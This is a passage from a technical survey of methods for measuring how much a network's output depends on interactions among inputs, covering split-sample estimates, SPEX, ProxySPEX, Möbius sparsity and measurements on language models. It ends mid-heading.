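In simulations, Shyamal and colleagues fitted pairwise models with 56, 211 and 466 coefficients to 200, 1,000 and 1,000 runs, or roughly two to five runs per coefficient, and a probability of one half still gave the smallest errors. By the regression formula above, two runs per coefficient double the unexplained share, and five raise it by a quarter. A pairwise regression on 100 inputs has 5,051 coefficients, so it needs about 10,000 to 25,000 runs.

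A designed set of combinations gives slightly more accurate estimates than a random one. With eight inputs and an additive function, a classical 64-run design had a mean squared error of 0.14, compared with 0.16 for 64 random runs. A probability of one half remained best in simulations where the fitted model left out the true function's highest-order interactions.

For text, however, this probability means masking half the words. An analyst may prefer to mask only ten words out of 100 on average to keep the text readable. Shyamal and colleagues show that, for an additive model, giving every word the same 10% chance of being masked is near-optimal under this limit. The result then describes lightly masked text, which affects the interaction shares as explained in the previous section.

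### Why squaring estimated coefficients invents interactions

The weight at each order is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients, so it is tempting to estimate every coefficient from the sample, square the estimates and add them up. But squaring turns random errors into positive contributions. The natural estimate of a coefficient is the average of y · x_S over the N runs, where y is the measured output. Its expected square is

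f̂(S)² + (average of y² − f̂(S)²)/N

The second term is tiny for one coefficient, but there can be thousands of coefficients at the same order. With 50 inputs, there are 19,600 triples. If the outputs have mean zero and there are 12,000 runs, the second terms for all the triples add up to about 19,600/12,000, or 1.6, times the variance of the outputs, even if the network has no three-way interactions.

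The table shows the result for an exactly additive network with 50 equally important inputs, as multiples of its variance. The last column is for a corrected estimate:

| Order | Number of sets | True weight | Sum of squared estimates | Standard error of split-sample estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 19,600 | 0 | 1.63 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 230,300 | 0 | 19.2 | 0.09 |

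The sum at order 1 is 1.00, which is about right. If the analyst stops at triples and divides by the total, this additive network appears to have an interaction share of 63%.

*Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (Biau, 2026) includes the same quantity in a bound on prediction error. It is the number of coefficients times the average squared output, divided by the number of runs. A nonzero mean raises the average squared output, so the false weight is larger if the mean isn't subtracted first. If the mean is twice the standard deviation, the false weight is five times what it would be with the mean subtracted.

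The analyst can remove the bias by splitting the runs into two halves, estimating every coefficient separately in each, and multiplying the two estimates of each coefficient instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product of the errors averages zero and the product of the estimates averages f̂(S)². Individual products can be negative, and so can the estimated weight of a whole order. The analyst should keep these negative values, since setting them to zero brings the bias back.

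The false weight from squaring grows with the number of sets, but the standard error after splitting grows only roughly as the square root of that number. With 12,000 runs, the analyst can measure the combined weight of all 19,600 triples to within about 3 percentage points, even though almost none of the individual coefficients can be distinguished from zero. At order 5, the standard error exceeds 20 points and the estimate is of little use.

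### The order profile from pairs of runs

With hundreds of inputs, there are too many triples to estimate a coefficient for each, even with split samples. Sampling correlated pairs of input combinations avoids this problem because it doesn't require estimating individual coefficients. The correlation between the outputs of the two combinations is the sum over k of ρᵏ times the share of variance at order k, where ρ is the correlation between their inputs (see the earlier section on noise stability).

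An especially informative choice is ρ = −1, which compares each combination with its exact opposite. Flipping every input reverses the sign of all odd-order terms and leaves even-order terms alone. The correlation between the two outputs is therefore the even-order share minus the odd-order share:

even-order share = (1 + correlation)/2

Suppose the true shares are 80% at order 1, 15% at order 2 and 5% at order 3. The correlation between opposite combinations is then −0.70, which gives an even-order share of 15%. For pairs with ρ = 0.5, the correlation is

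0.5 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.125 × 0.05 = 0.444

If there are no interactions above order 3, the 15% must come from order 2 and the other 85% from orders 1 and 3. The value 0.444 then requires 80% from order 1 and 5% from order 3. With 10,000 pairs of runs for each correlation, or 40,000 runs in all, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points for the even-order share and 2 points for the order-3 share.

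These standard errors do not depend on the number of inputs. With the same 40,000 runs, a split-sample estimate of the weight of the triples has a standard error below 1 point for 50 inputs, about 2 points for 100, and more than 60 points for 1,000. Split samples are therefore better when there are few inputs, and correlated pairs are better when there are many.

The division by order is less reliable when higher orders are present. A four-way interaction counts as even, so the calculation above would attribute it to pairs. Adding correlations at other values of ρ helps separate the orders, but the powers of ρ are so similar that small measurement errors produce large errors in the shares. Measurement noise also weakens every correlation, so the analyst has to estimate the noise from repeated runs and correct for it.

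Geneticists use a related calculation for DNA sequences. *Inference and Visualization of Complex Genotype–Phenotype Maps* uses measurements covering nearly all 262,144 sequences of nine nucleotides and calculates the correlation between the outputs of pairs of sequences that differ at a given number of positions. The analysis first filled in missing sequences by minimizing interactions, then switched to a method based on these correlations to better capture the strong interactions in the data.

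### SPEX: searching for a few large interactions

Split samples and correlated pairs measure how much variance comes from interactions of a given order, but they don't identify the inputs responsible. Listing every candidate set of inputs soon becomes impossible. Biau calculates that a million runs are enough to have one per coefficient up to order 3 with 100 inputs, but only up to order 2 with 1,000. He also proves that if the only assumption is a limit on total influence, the best achievable worst-case error is roughly inversely proportional to the highest order the runs can cover. Halving the error with 100 inputs could therefore require going from order 3 to order 6, and there are 1.3 billion coefficients up to order 6.

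To get further, the analyst has to assume more about the network. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that a small number of Fourier coefficients account for most of the variance (sparsity), and that the large coefficients involve few inputs, usually fewer than five. Their algorithm, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), works in four steps.

The algorithm uses structured masks, which it builds from eight imaginary master switches. It connects each real input to a random selection of the switches, and flipping one switch flips every input connected to it. The switches have 2⁸ = 256 settings, which produce 256 masks. A Walsh-Hadamard transform turns the network's outputs on these masks into 256 numbers. Each number is the sum of all the coefficients whose products of inputs take the same values on all 256 masks, so we can think of it as a bin containing those coefficients. If only a few coefficients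 are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.

**Shifts.** The bin's total doesn't identify which set of inputs it comes from, so the algorithm repeats all 256 runs with a chosen group of inputs flipped in every mask. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if an odd number of its inputs are in the group. Suppose a bin contains 0.4, and flipping input 3 or input 7 alone changes it to −0.4, while flipping any other input leaves it at 0.4. The coefficient belongs to the pair {3, 7}.

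To decode which inputs interact, SPEX flips overlapping groups of inputs chosen according to a BCH code, which is used to correct errors in digital transmissions. For 100 inputs, this takes 40 shifts, compared with 100 if the inputs were flipped one at a time. A standard decoding algorithm treats the pattern of sign changes as a corrupted message and converts it back into a set of inputs. Small coefficients in the same bin can cause wrong signs. With the paper's settings, basic decoding is guaranteed to work if the number of wrong signs plus the number of inputs in the set is at most five, so it tolerates fewer wrong signs for larger interactions.

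SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent arrangements of the master-switch connections. Two coefficients that share a bin in one arrangement will probably fall in different bins in another. When SPEX identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from its bin in all three arrangements, which may leave another large coefficient alone in its bin. It continues until it finds no more coefficients. The surrogate model is the sum of the recovered terms.

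For 100 inputs, SPEX needs 3 arrangements × 256 masks × 41 versions (40 shifted and one unshifted), or 31,488 runs. For 1,000 inputs it needs only 43,008, because the number of shifts grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. For up to 14 inputs, testing every combination takes fewer runs than the 16,128 to 21,504 that SPEX prescribes at these settings.

### What SPEX recovered

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks. In the first, DistilBERT, a small language model, classified 160 film reviews. The inputs were words, and the output was the model's raw score for "positive". The other two tasks used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 questions each, and the output measured how likely the model was to produce its original answer from the masked text. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the inputs were sentences. DROP questions require counting or arithmetic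 on a paragraph, and the inputs were words.

The table gives the average R² on 10,000 new masks per example. The additive column shows results for a regression on random masks, and the pairwise column shows results with all two-way terms added, where computing them was feasible.

| Task and number of inputs | Runs, thousands | Additive | Pairwise | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16–22 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
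| Reviews, 32–63 words | 22–28 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 128–255 words | 31–35 | 0.63 | – | 0.82 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43 | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 22–28 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 35–39 | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 16–22 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 22–28 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28–31 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |

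Estimation error is small with this many runs, so the additive column implies that interactions account for roughly 16% to 71% of the variance in these groups, at least when about half the text is masked. Adding the pairs closes most of the gap for reviews of 32 to 63 words, but only half of it for short HotpotQA examples, where a regression with all interactions up to order 4 reaches 0.84.

SPEX improves on the additive regression in every row, by between 4 and 49 percentage points, but listing all the pairs works slightly better than SPEX in HotpotQA examples with 32 to 63 sentences. Its advantage is clearest on long texts, where listing pairs is impractical. For the longest reviews, SPEX uses an average of 82 terms, far fewer than the number of words, and still beats a regression with a term for every word.

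SHAP values predict these outputs worse than always predicting the average, which would give an R² of 0. Their R² is −0.25 for reviews of 32 to 63 words and −17 for the longest reviews. The definition of SHAP values does not require them to fit masked versions of a text.

Kang and colleagues also compared the interactions with human annotations of the HotpotQA sentences needed for each answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three annotated sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets, and that the annotations were a flat list. Such a list can confirm that SPEX found relevant sentences, but not that the model combined them as the interaction implies.

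Changing the inputs is a better test. GPT-4o mini usually gave the wrong answer when asked whether to leave the lever alone as a trolley headed away from five people. SPEX found a four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with a synonym made little difference, while replacing all four words almost eliminated the errors. This confirms that the words matter together. Showing that all four have to change would require testing the other subsets too, but there are only 16 combinations in total.

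### When there are too many large coefficients

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity. This can happen because too many large coefficients share bins. With 256 bins and 100 equally large coefficients, a coefficient has a 97% chance of being alone in its bin in at least one of the three arrangements, but with 1,000 coefficients the chance falls to 6%. The algorithm then stalls because it identifies too few coefficients to isolate the others by subtracting the known ones from shared bins.

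Single-input effects count as coefficients too, so an additive network with 1,000 equally important words is a hard case for SPEX, even though a regression with 1,001 parameters fits it easily. A sensible precaution is to fit the additive model first and then search for interactions in its residuals.

A simple rule can also have many Fourier coefficients. The AND of ten switches has 1,024 equal coefficients, which would fall at least four to a bin. Its Möbius expansion has only one term, but Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm for sparse Möbius expansions failed in practice because the correlated products amplified noise.

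*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, provides some independent evidence for sparsity. It finds that only a small fraction of interactions in language models are relatively large and that most are close to zero. But an additive model's error depends just as much on the total weight of the small interactions. If each of 19,600 triples accounted for a thousandth of a percent of the variance, each would be too small to notice, but together they would account for about 20%.

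For moderate numbers of inputs, Kang and colleagues suggest working without the codes by listing every set of inputs up to a low order and fitting a coefficient for each set with the LASSO. This regression penalizes the absolute size of the coefficients and so sets many to zero. If few interactions are nonzero, it can work with fewer runs than coefficients. The LASSO with ±1 products typically predicted better than similar regressions with 0/1 products.

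### ProxySPEX: using small interactions to find larger ones

ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by also assuming that when an interaction is large, some smaller subsets of its inputs usually have large coefficients too. Butler and colleagues call this assumption hierarchy. For example, if {1, 2, 3} matters, {1, 2} and {1} probably do as well. A search can then start with single inputs and build up to larger sets.

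Decision trees search in this way. A tree first splits the data on the input that reduces the prediction error most, say input 1. It then looks for the best split within each half, and finds input 2 if the effect of input 2 depends on input 1. Gradient boosting builds many small trees, each fitted to the errors that remain after the previous ones.

ProxySPEX fits boosted trees to the outputs for random masks, then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients with a method from Gorji and colleagues. The conversion works up from the leaves. Where a tree splits on input i, suppose a set S that doesn't contain i has coefficients a and b in the two branches. The coefficient of S is then (a + b)/2, and the coefficient of S together with i is half the difference between a and b. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to match the accuracy of the full trees.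 It may then re-estimate them by regression on the original runs.

To measure hierarchy, Butler and colleagues took the k largest coefficients from accurate SPEX surrogates. For each coefficient's set of inputs, they calculated what fraction of the subsets with one input removed were also among the k largest. The average was above 80% for both film reviews and image captions. This average overstates the evidence for hierarchy, because removing the input from a single-input set leaves the empty set, whose coefficient is the constant. Whenever the constant is among the k largest, every single-input set scores 100%, so a list made up mostly of single inputs automatically gets a high average. An average over sets of two or more inputs would be more convincing.

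The prediction results are stronger evidence. Butler and colleagues used longer examples from the three SPEX tasks and added captioned images from MS-COCO, which they scored with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. It is unclear which model produced the results for the two question-answering tasks, because the main text lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models and the appendix lists the 3-billion-parameter model from the SPEX paper.

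The number of runs was α · n · log₂ n, with α between 2 and 8, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX predicted the outputs for new masks about 15% to 25% better than an additive LASSO, and it kept improving with more runs after the LASSO had stopped. On the review and caption tasks, ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for the same accuracy. Because fitting the trees takes time, the overall speedup was only about three times for reviews and five times for captions.

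Hierarchy can fail even when sparsity holds. In one simulation, the function was a sum of ten random five-input products, with no smaller terms. No single input had any effect on average, so a tree had no basis for choosing its first split, and the boosted trees predicted poorly. In principle, SPEX suits this function because ten coefficients easily fit into separate bins. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) instead looks for interactions using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables. It reports strong results on functions with few Fourier terms, even when data are scarce or noisy.

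Even when the trees predict well, their coefficients describe the trees and not the network. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, correct for this by estimating the interactions in the difference between the network and the trees. Their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, but the correction brings back the noise of direct estimates. For Shapley interactions of order k among n inputs, the correction's variance can grow like nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of runs. They recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of runs is far above nᵏ⁻¹, which is 10,000 for triples among 100 inputs.

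A surrogate's order profile can also understate high-order interactions. SPEX rarely recovers sets of more than five inputs at its usual settings, and ProxySPEX favours sets whose subsets also have large coefficients. If a SPEX surrogate has an R² of 0.71 and almost no weight above order 3, the unexplained 29% of the variance could still be at high orders. Split samples or correlated pairs are better for measuring each order's share of the variance, while the search methods are better for identifying which inputs interact.

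Butler and colleagues also treated 96 attention heads (components that move information between words) in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as switches. After 5,000 runs, ProxySPEX chose better heads to keep than the additive LASSO did, as measured by accuracy on history questions. For some purposes, though, an additive search is enough. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the five heads that matter most for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B. Its additive method searched all 1,024 heads with 300 runs and did about as well as ProxySPEX did on 96 heads with 500 runs. ProxySPEX had ten times as many runs in its original experiment, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better with ample data.

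## Measurements on classifiers

Even before training, a neural network's output is much closer to additive than a table of random numbers is. *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* (Yang and Salman, 2019) explains why for fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. As Gorji and colleagues summarize it, a very wide network with random weights behaves like a random sum of products of its inputs, and the expected squared coefficient of a product falls as its order rises. The decline holds separately for odd and even orders, so the expected squared coefficient can be larger for a fourth-order product than for a third-order one.

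### What an untrained network looks like

Smaller coefficients do not guarantee a small total weight, because there are more sets of inputs at higher orders. To get the total, we can use the covariance between a random network's outputs on two input combinations, which depends only on the correlation c between the combinations. Take one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and no bias terms. Rescaled to equal 1 at c = 1, the covariance is

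K(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π = 0.318 + 0.5c + 0.159c² + 0.013c⁴ + …

Noise stability has the same form, with the weight at order k multiplied by the k-th power of the correlation. With many inputs, the number in front of cᵏ is therefore the expected weight at order k. Each further hidden layer applies K once more, to the result of the previous layer. Dividing by the expected variance gives these shares:

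| Hidden layers | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 60% | 27% | 6% | 7% |
| 3 | 51% | 27% | 9% | 13% |

For a network with one hidden layer and 100 inputs, the expected squared coefficient of a pair is about 155 times smaller than that of a single input. But there are about 50 times as many pairs as inputs, so the total weight of the pairs is almost a third of the order-1 weight.

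An additive surrogate with an R² of 0.7 therefore fits a trained network no better than it would fit a random network with one hidden layer. The table is a more useful baseline than random scores, whose expected order-1 share is almost zero with 100 inputs.

Training tends to preserve the preference for low orders. Yang and Salman found that, in the standard approximation for very wide networks, gradient descent corrects errors in higher-order Fourier coefficients more slowly. The network fits single-input effects first and needs much longer to fit a product of ten inputs. The approximation assumes that the weights hardly move during training, which is not true of most networks in use. However, Gorji and colleagues tested networks of ordinary width in 2023 and found that they too had less tendency to learn high-order terms.

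The transformers of Haris and colleagues learned the XOR of two or three hidden inputs, so the preference does not limit what a network can learn.

### Sparse Fourier surrogates for trees and networks

Gorji and colleagues relied on this preference when they replaced models with short Fourier expansions to compute SHAP values. They presented the method in 2024 and a revised version in a 2025 NeurIPS paper. How well the expansion fits depends on the type of model.

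The expansion can be exact for decision trees. A tree of depth d tests at most d inputs on the way to any leaf, so it has no interactions above order d. Adding or averaging many such trees does not raise this limit. The depth limit therefore restricts a shallow forest to low-order interactions on any dataset.

Gorji and colleagues built random forests of 20 trees, with maximum depths from 3 to 8, for four datasets. They dropped small Fourier coefficients but kept at least 99.95% of the squared weight. The resulting SHAP values matched those from the standard tree algorithm with an R² of at least 0.99.

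Neural networks have no such limit, so short expansions only approximate them. The networks in these experiments had three hidden layers of 300 units. One predicted the brightness of a fluorescent protein from 13 possible mutations, and the other predicted the running time of a matrix calculation on a graphics processor from 40 yes/no inputs. Gorji and colleagues dropped coefficients below cutoffs between 0.0001 and 0.05. Higher cutoffs made the SHAP values faster to compute but less accurate.

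Accurate SHAP values are weak evidence that a surrogate fits the network because, as explained earlier, even-order terms such as pairs do not affect Shapley values that compare "all on" with "all off". *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) uses this fact in its algorithm, OddSHAP. The algorithm first fits boosted trees to find promising interactions of odd order, then fits a regression that contains only single inputs and those interactions.

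A surrogate that fits a model's outputs well does have SHAP values close to the model's. *SHAP values through General Fourier Representations* (2025) proves that dropping Fourier terms changes the SHAP values by an amount bounded by the size of the dropped part. An analyst still has to measure the fit to the outputs before trusting the surrogate's SHAP values.

*SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* later applied the approach to biological sequences. It uses a sparse Fourier transform to find high-order interactions in models of protein fitness, DNA repair and the effectiveness of guide RNAs, which direct gene-editing enzymes to their targets.

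### Fit of low-order models on tabular data

Ferrere and colleagues (2025) measured the fit to the outputs directly. They trained boosted trees and neural networks on four regression datasets and a random forest on each of two classification datasets, then fitted sums of their rescaled products to the predictions. The table omits the mushroom classifier, whose result was also close to 100%. "Accuracy" is the model's own R² on test data or, for the chess endgame, the fraction of correct labels.

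| Dataset | Yes/no inputs | Highest order fitted | R² for trees | R² for network | Accuracy of trees | Accuracy of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein brightness, 13 mutations | 13 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Chess endgame | 35 | 1 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 | – |
| Running time of matrix calculation | 40 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Fitness of protein GB1 | 80 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
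| Protein brightness, 233 mutations | 233 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.72 |

Only the first row is a standard Boolean test, because its data contain all 8,192 combinations once each. Single mutations and pairs account for at least 93% of the variance in the network's output, compared with roughly 80% for an untrained network with three hidden layers. The trees also reach 93%, and both models predict the measured brightness almost equally well, so the concentration of variance at low orders is probably due to the protein as much as to the network.

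The 80 inputs for GB1 encode which of 20 amino acids occupies each of four sites, and the data cover 149,361 of the 160,000 possible proteins. A pairwise fit includes every interaction between two sites but leaves a third of the variance unexplained. Some of this may come from the penalty that Ferrere and colleagues placed on large coefficients. The rest must come from interactions among three or four sites.

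In the last row, an additive model reproduces the trees almost perfectly, but the trees explain only 59% of the variance in the measured brightness. The network predicts brightness better and is less additive. The matrix calculation shows the same pattern. Better models may have learned real interactions that weaker ones missed, so an additive fit to a weak model does not show how additive a stronger model trained on the same data will be.

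Ferrere and colleagues measured the fit on the same rows they used for fitting. This matters little here, because even the GB1 fit has only 3,241 coefficients for 149,361 rows. It matters more that, as with the mushroom classifier, the results below the table's first row describe only the combinations in the data. For 40 and 80 inputs, the table gives only the combined R² of single inputs and pairs, so it doesn't show how well a purely additive model fits.

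The sparse interaction networks of Enouen and Liu (2022) ranked intensive-care patients only slightly better when they included pairwise interactions. This is compatible with the much larger interaction shares in the table. A network can have large interactions that hardly improve its predictions, and changes in its outputs don't affect a ranking score if the patients stay in the same order.

### Why transformers favour low sensitivity

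The theory for fully connected networks does not explain transformers, which combine words through attention, a weighted average over positions. *Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) starts from the difficulty transformers have with XOR over long inputs. A transformer can represent this function, but it rarely learns a version that also works on longer inputs.

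Attention contributes to the problem. If the network averages over 1,000 words, changing one word moves the average by about a thousandth. To reverse the output after any single change, later layers have to amplify these differences, which also amplifies small errors in the weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers whose outputs are sensitive to many input positions occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. A slight change to the weights ruins the function, so training is unlikely to find such a point or stay there.

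Low sensitivity is a weaker property than additivity because it only keeps the average interaction order low. An average order of 3 is very low for a text of 256 words, but a function with that average could consist entirely of three-way interactions. The theory explains why we should not expect interactions among hundreds of words, but it does not determine whether to use an additive surrogate or a pairwise one.

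*Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021) estimates the sensitivity of 15 language tasks, meaning how many separate parts of a text can each reverse the correct answer when changed alone. Sensitivity was higher in GLUE, a collection of difficult language-understanding tasks, than in simple text classification, and it predicted how well simple word-based classifiers would perform.

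A short calculation shows why such classifiers struggle. Suppose a label comes from an additive score with a single cutoff. Each input can then push the label in only one direction, so its influence equals the absolute value of its order-1 coefficient. The squares of these n coefficients add up to at most 1, and so

total influence of the label ≤ √n

If a classifier applies one cutoff to an additive score, its total influence is at most √n, where n is the number of words. For 100 words, the limit is 10, while the XOR of 100 words has a total influence of 100. A measured total influence above √n therefore rules out this kind of classifier without any need to estimate coefficients. The bound requires independent inputs that are each on half the time.

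The results of Kang and colleagues are consistent with this. Their additive surrogate regressions explained more of the variance for film reviews than for questions that require combining several facts or doing arithmetic. The models and output scales also differed, so the task may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Sparse interactions in Ren and colleagues

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, approach the question through the Möbius expansion. They measure the log-odds of the correct answer, mask some inputs, and ask how many Möbius coefficients are large. Their proof that this number is small has three conditions:

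- No interaction has more than M inputs.
- The average output never falls as more inputs become visible.
- When fewer inputs are visible, the average output does not fall too sharply. If ū(m) is the average with m visible inputs, measured from the fully masked output, then ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ · ū(m) for every smaller number m′.

The theorem limits the number of large coefficients at each order to roughly n^(p+δ), where δ is a correction term. The limit becomes weak when positive and negative interactions of the same order nearly cancel.

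Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, with 1,000 sentences from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They chose ten words per sentence as inputs, which gives 1,024 sets. The second condition held for 85% to 90% of the sentences. In those sentences, an average of 29 to 51 coefficients, depending on the model, exceeded 5% of the largest one. The average was 43 to 80 in the other sentences, so sparsity did not require the condition. The theoretical limit was 184 to 293.

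These counts are evidence against an additive description in the Möbius sense, even though they are small next to 1,024. Ten words can have at most ten single-word effects, so an average of 29 large coefficients includes at least 19 interactions, and an average of 51 includes at least 41. The first condition is also weak in the comparison with the theoretical limit, where Ren and colleagues set M to 9 and so excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

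The exponent p averaged between 1.1 and 1.2, close to 1, its value for an additive function. In such a function, every visible word adds its own contribution, so the average output is proportional to the number of visible words. But p ≈ 1 does not show that a function is additive, because interactions can cancel in this average. If the pair coefficients add up to zero, they have no effect on ū(m) at any m, however large each one is.

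Individual interactions can be large. PointNet++, a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes, recognized motorbikes partly through the combination of the light and the front wheel. In five examples, this interaction raised the log-odds by 1.72 to 1.96, multiplying the odds by about six or seven. Ren and colleagues also found few large coefficients in networks for handwritten digits, faces and tabular data.

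They list cases where sparsity fails, including XOR and random noise. Noise is a particular problem for this expansion because a coefficient of order k sums 2ᵏ outputs, so its noise variance is 2ᵏ times that of one output, or 1,024 times for ten words. Sparsity also fails for a rule such as "sky if any blue patch is visible", an OR that has 1,023 nonzero Möbius coefficients for ten patches.

### The missing middle in Deng and colleagues

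Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, reported that networks encode very simple and very complex interactions more readily than those of middle complexity. This appears to contradict both the theory of low orders and the finding of few large interactions. However, "order" has a different meaning in their work. They always study a pair of inputs, i and j, and the order m is the number of other inputs that are visible:

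I⁽ᵐ⁾(i, j) = average over sets S of m other inputs of [f(S, i, j) − f(S, i) − f(S, j) + f(S)]

Here f(S, i, j) is the output when S, i and j are visible and everything else is masked. A high-order interaction in this sense is an interaction between two image regions when almost the whole image is visible, and it need not involve many regions jointly.

To see how the definitions differ, we can apply them to known functions of ten inputs:

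| Function | Order-1 share | Möbius terms above 5% of the largest | Strength of I⁽ᵐ⁾ as m rises from 0 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ±1 inputs | 100% | 10 | zero |
| Sum of all 45 pair products | 0% | 55 | constant |
| Product of all ten inputs | 0% | 386 | constant |
| AND | 1% | 1 | zero until m = 8 |
| Random scores | about 1% | most | strong at both ends, weak in the middle |

The second function has all its variance at order 2 and the third has all its variance at order 10, but Deng and colleagues' measure gives the same flat curve for both, so it cannot be used to determine the Fourier orders. A function can also be extremely sparse and almost entirely non-additive, as AND is with its single Möbius term.

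The last row also suggests that averaging could explain the missing middle. There is one way to have none of the eight other inputs visible and one way to have all of them visible, but there are 70 ways to have four visible. Averaging over 70 contexts cancels much of the variation, so for random scores I⁽ᵐ⁾ is about eight times stronger at the ends than in the middle. The curve can therefore dip even if interactions are strong in each half-masked image, because their signs may differ between images.

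The Fourier coefficient of a pair is a quarter of the weighted average of I⁽ᵐ⁾, where each weight is proportional to the number of contexts of size m. For ten inputs, 93% of the weight falls on values of m from 2 to 6, so a pair can interact strongly when the image is nearly complete and still have a small Fourier coefficient. If the interaction varies with context, the variation appears in the Fourier spectrum as higher-order terms.

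These results do not conflict, because they concern different quantities. Random networks have most of their variance at low Fourier orders, while Ren and colleagues count large Möbius coefficients, and Deng and colleagues compare pair interactions at different levels of masking. Only the variance at each Fourier order gives the error of an additive model over all combinations. But judging by the curve of Deng and colleagues, interactions may be much stronger when most of the image is visible than the uniform average suggests, so anyone explaining decisions on complete images should also test under those conditions.

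### Activation spectroscopy for hidden units

Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, whose earlier work sorted influence by the number of inputs that must change together, applied the analysis to units inside the network rather than to words or image regions in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025). They treat the units in one layer as switches, active or inactive, and the rest of the network as a function from these switches to one output score. A large Fourier coefficient for a set of units means they affect the score jointly.

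A layer has too many sets of units to check each one, so the search extends the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which groups the possible sets by which units they contain. It estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, discards groups with small sums and divides the rest again. Reing and colleagues added constraints to avoid finding many redundant sets, and tested the method on synthetic functions, a classifier of handwritten digits and a transformer for sentiment analysis.

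Such an analysis can show whether a network spreads a feature over several units, but its interaction orders are specific to the chosen layer. Consider a network that computes XOR from two inputs coded 0 and 1, using two hidden ReLU units:

h₁ = max(0, z₁ + z₂)

h₂ = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The output is exactly additive in the hidden units' values, since the last layer only adds them up, but it is a pure interaction in the original inputs.

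## Measurements on language model responses

Boix-Adsera and Tessler ran the exact test on lists of animals, described earlier, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen, the separate effects of the animals accounted for 87.3% of the variance in the log-odds of choosing 5 over 7. Other studies of language models report strong interactions, but they vary different inputs and often measure a different output.

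### Two animals per slot

The animals came from a pool of 2,500. Boix-Adsera and Tessler calculated the log-odds from the probabilities that the model gave to the next token, so the outputs contain no sampling error. The first column of figures shows Qwen's average over 16 random draws of animals for ten slots:

| Order | Qwen2.5-7B | Random scores | Untrained network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
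| 1 | 87.3% | 1.0% | 73% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 4.4% | 23% |
| 3 and above | 3.2% | 94.6% | 3% |

The last column repeats the calculation for wide, fully connected networks from the previous section. This calculation is only a rough baseline because transformers have a different structure. But Qwen's response is clearly more additive than either comparison.

The best additive model leaves 12.7% of the variance in the log-odds unexplained, so its typical error is about 36% of their standard deviation. Adding all 45 pairs reduces the typical error to 18%. An average pair accounts for about 0.2% of the variance and an average single slot for 8.7%, so a typical pair coefficient is about a sixth the size of a typical single-slot coefficient.

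In Llama, orders 1 and 2 together accounted for 95.2% of the variance, and larger groups for the other 4.8%. In both models, the share fell with each higher order, and the pattern was the same for lists of 12 and 14 animals.

The decline that Boix-Adsera and Tessler describe as exponential does not have a constant rate. Qwen's share falls by a factor of about nine from order 1 to order 2. If it kept falling at that rate, only 1.2% of the variance would remain above order 2, but 3.2% does.

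The variance at the highest orders also shows that nearly all of the 12.7% interaction share must be real interaction rather than numerical noise. Orders 7 to 10 contain about 0.04% of the variance. Independent rounding errors would have 17% of their variance at those orders, so even if all of the 0.04% were noise, the total noise would be only about 0.2% of the variance.

A variant of the experiment replaced the animals with ten sentences, each with one paraphrase. Single-sentence effects again dominated. This result supports additivity between sentences but not between the words inside them.

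### Why the wider fits have a median R² of 0.75

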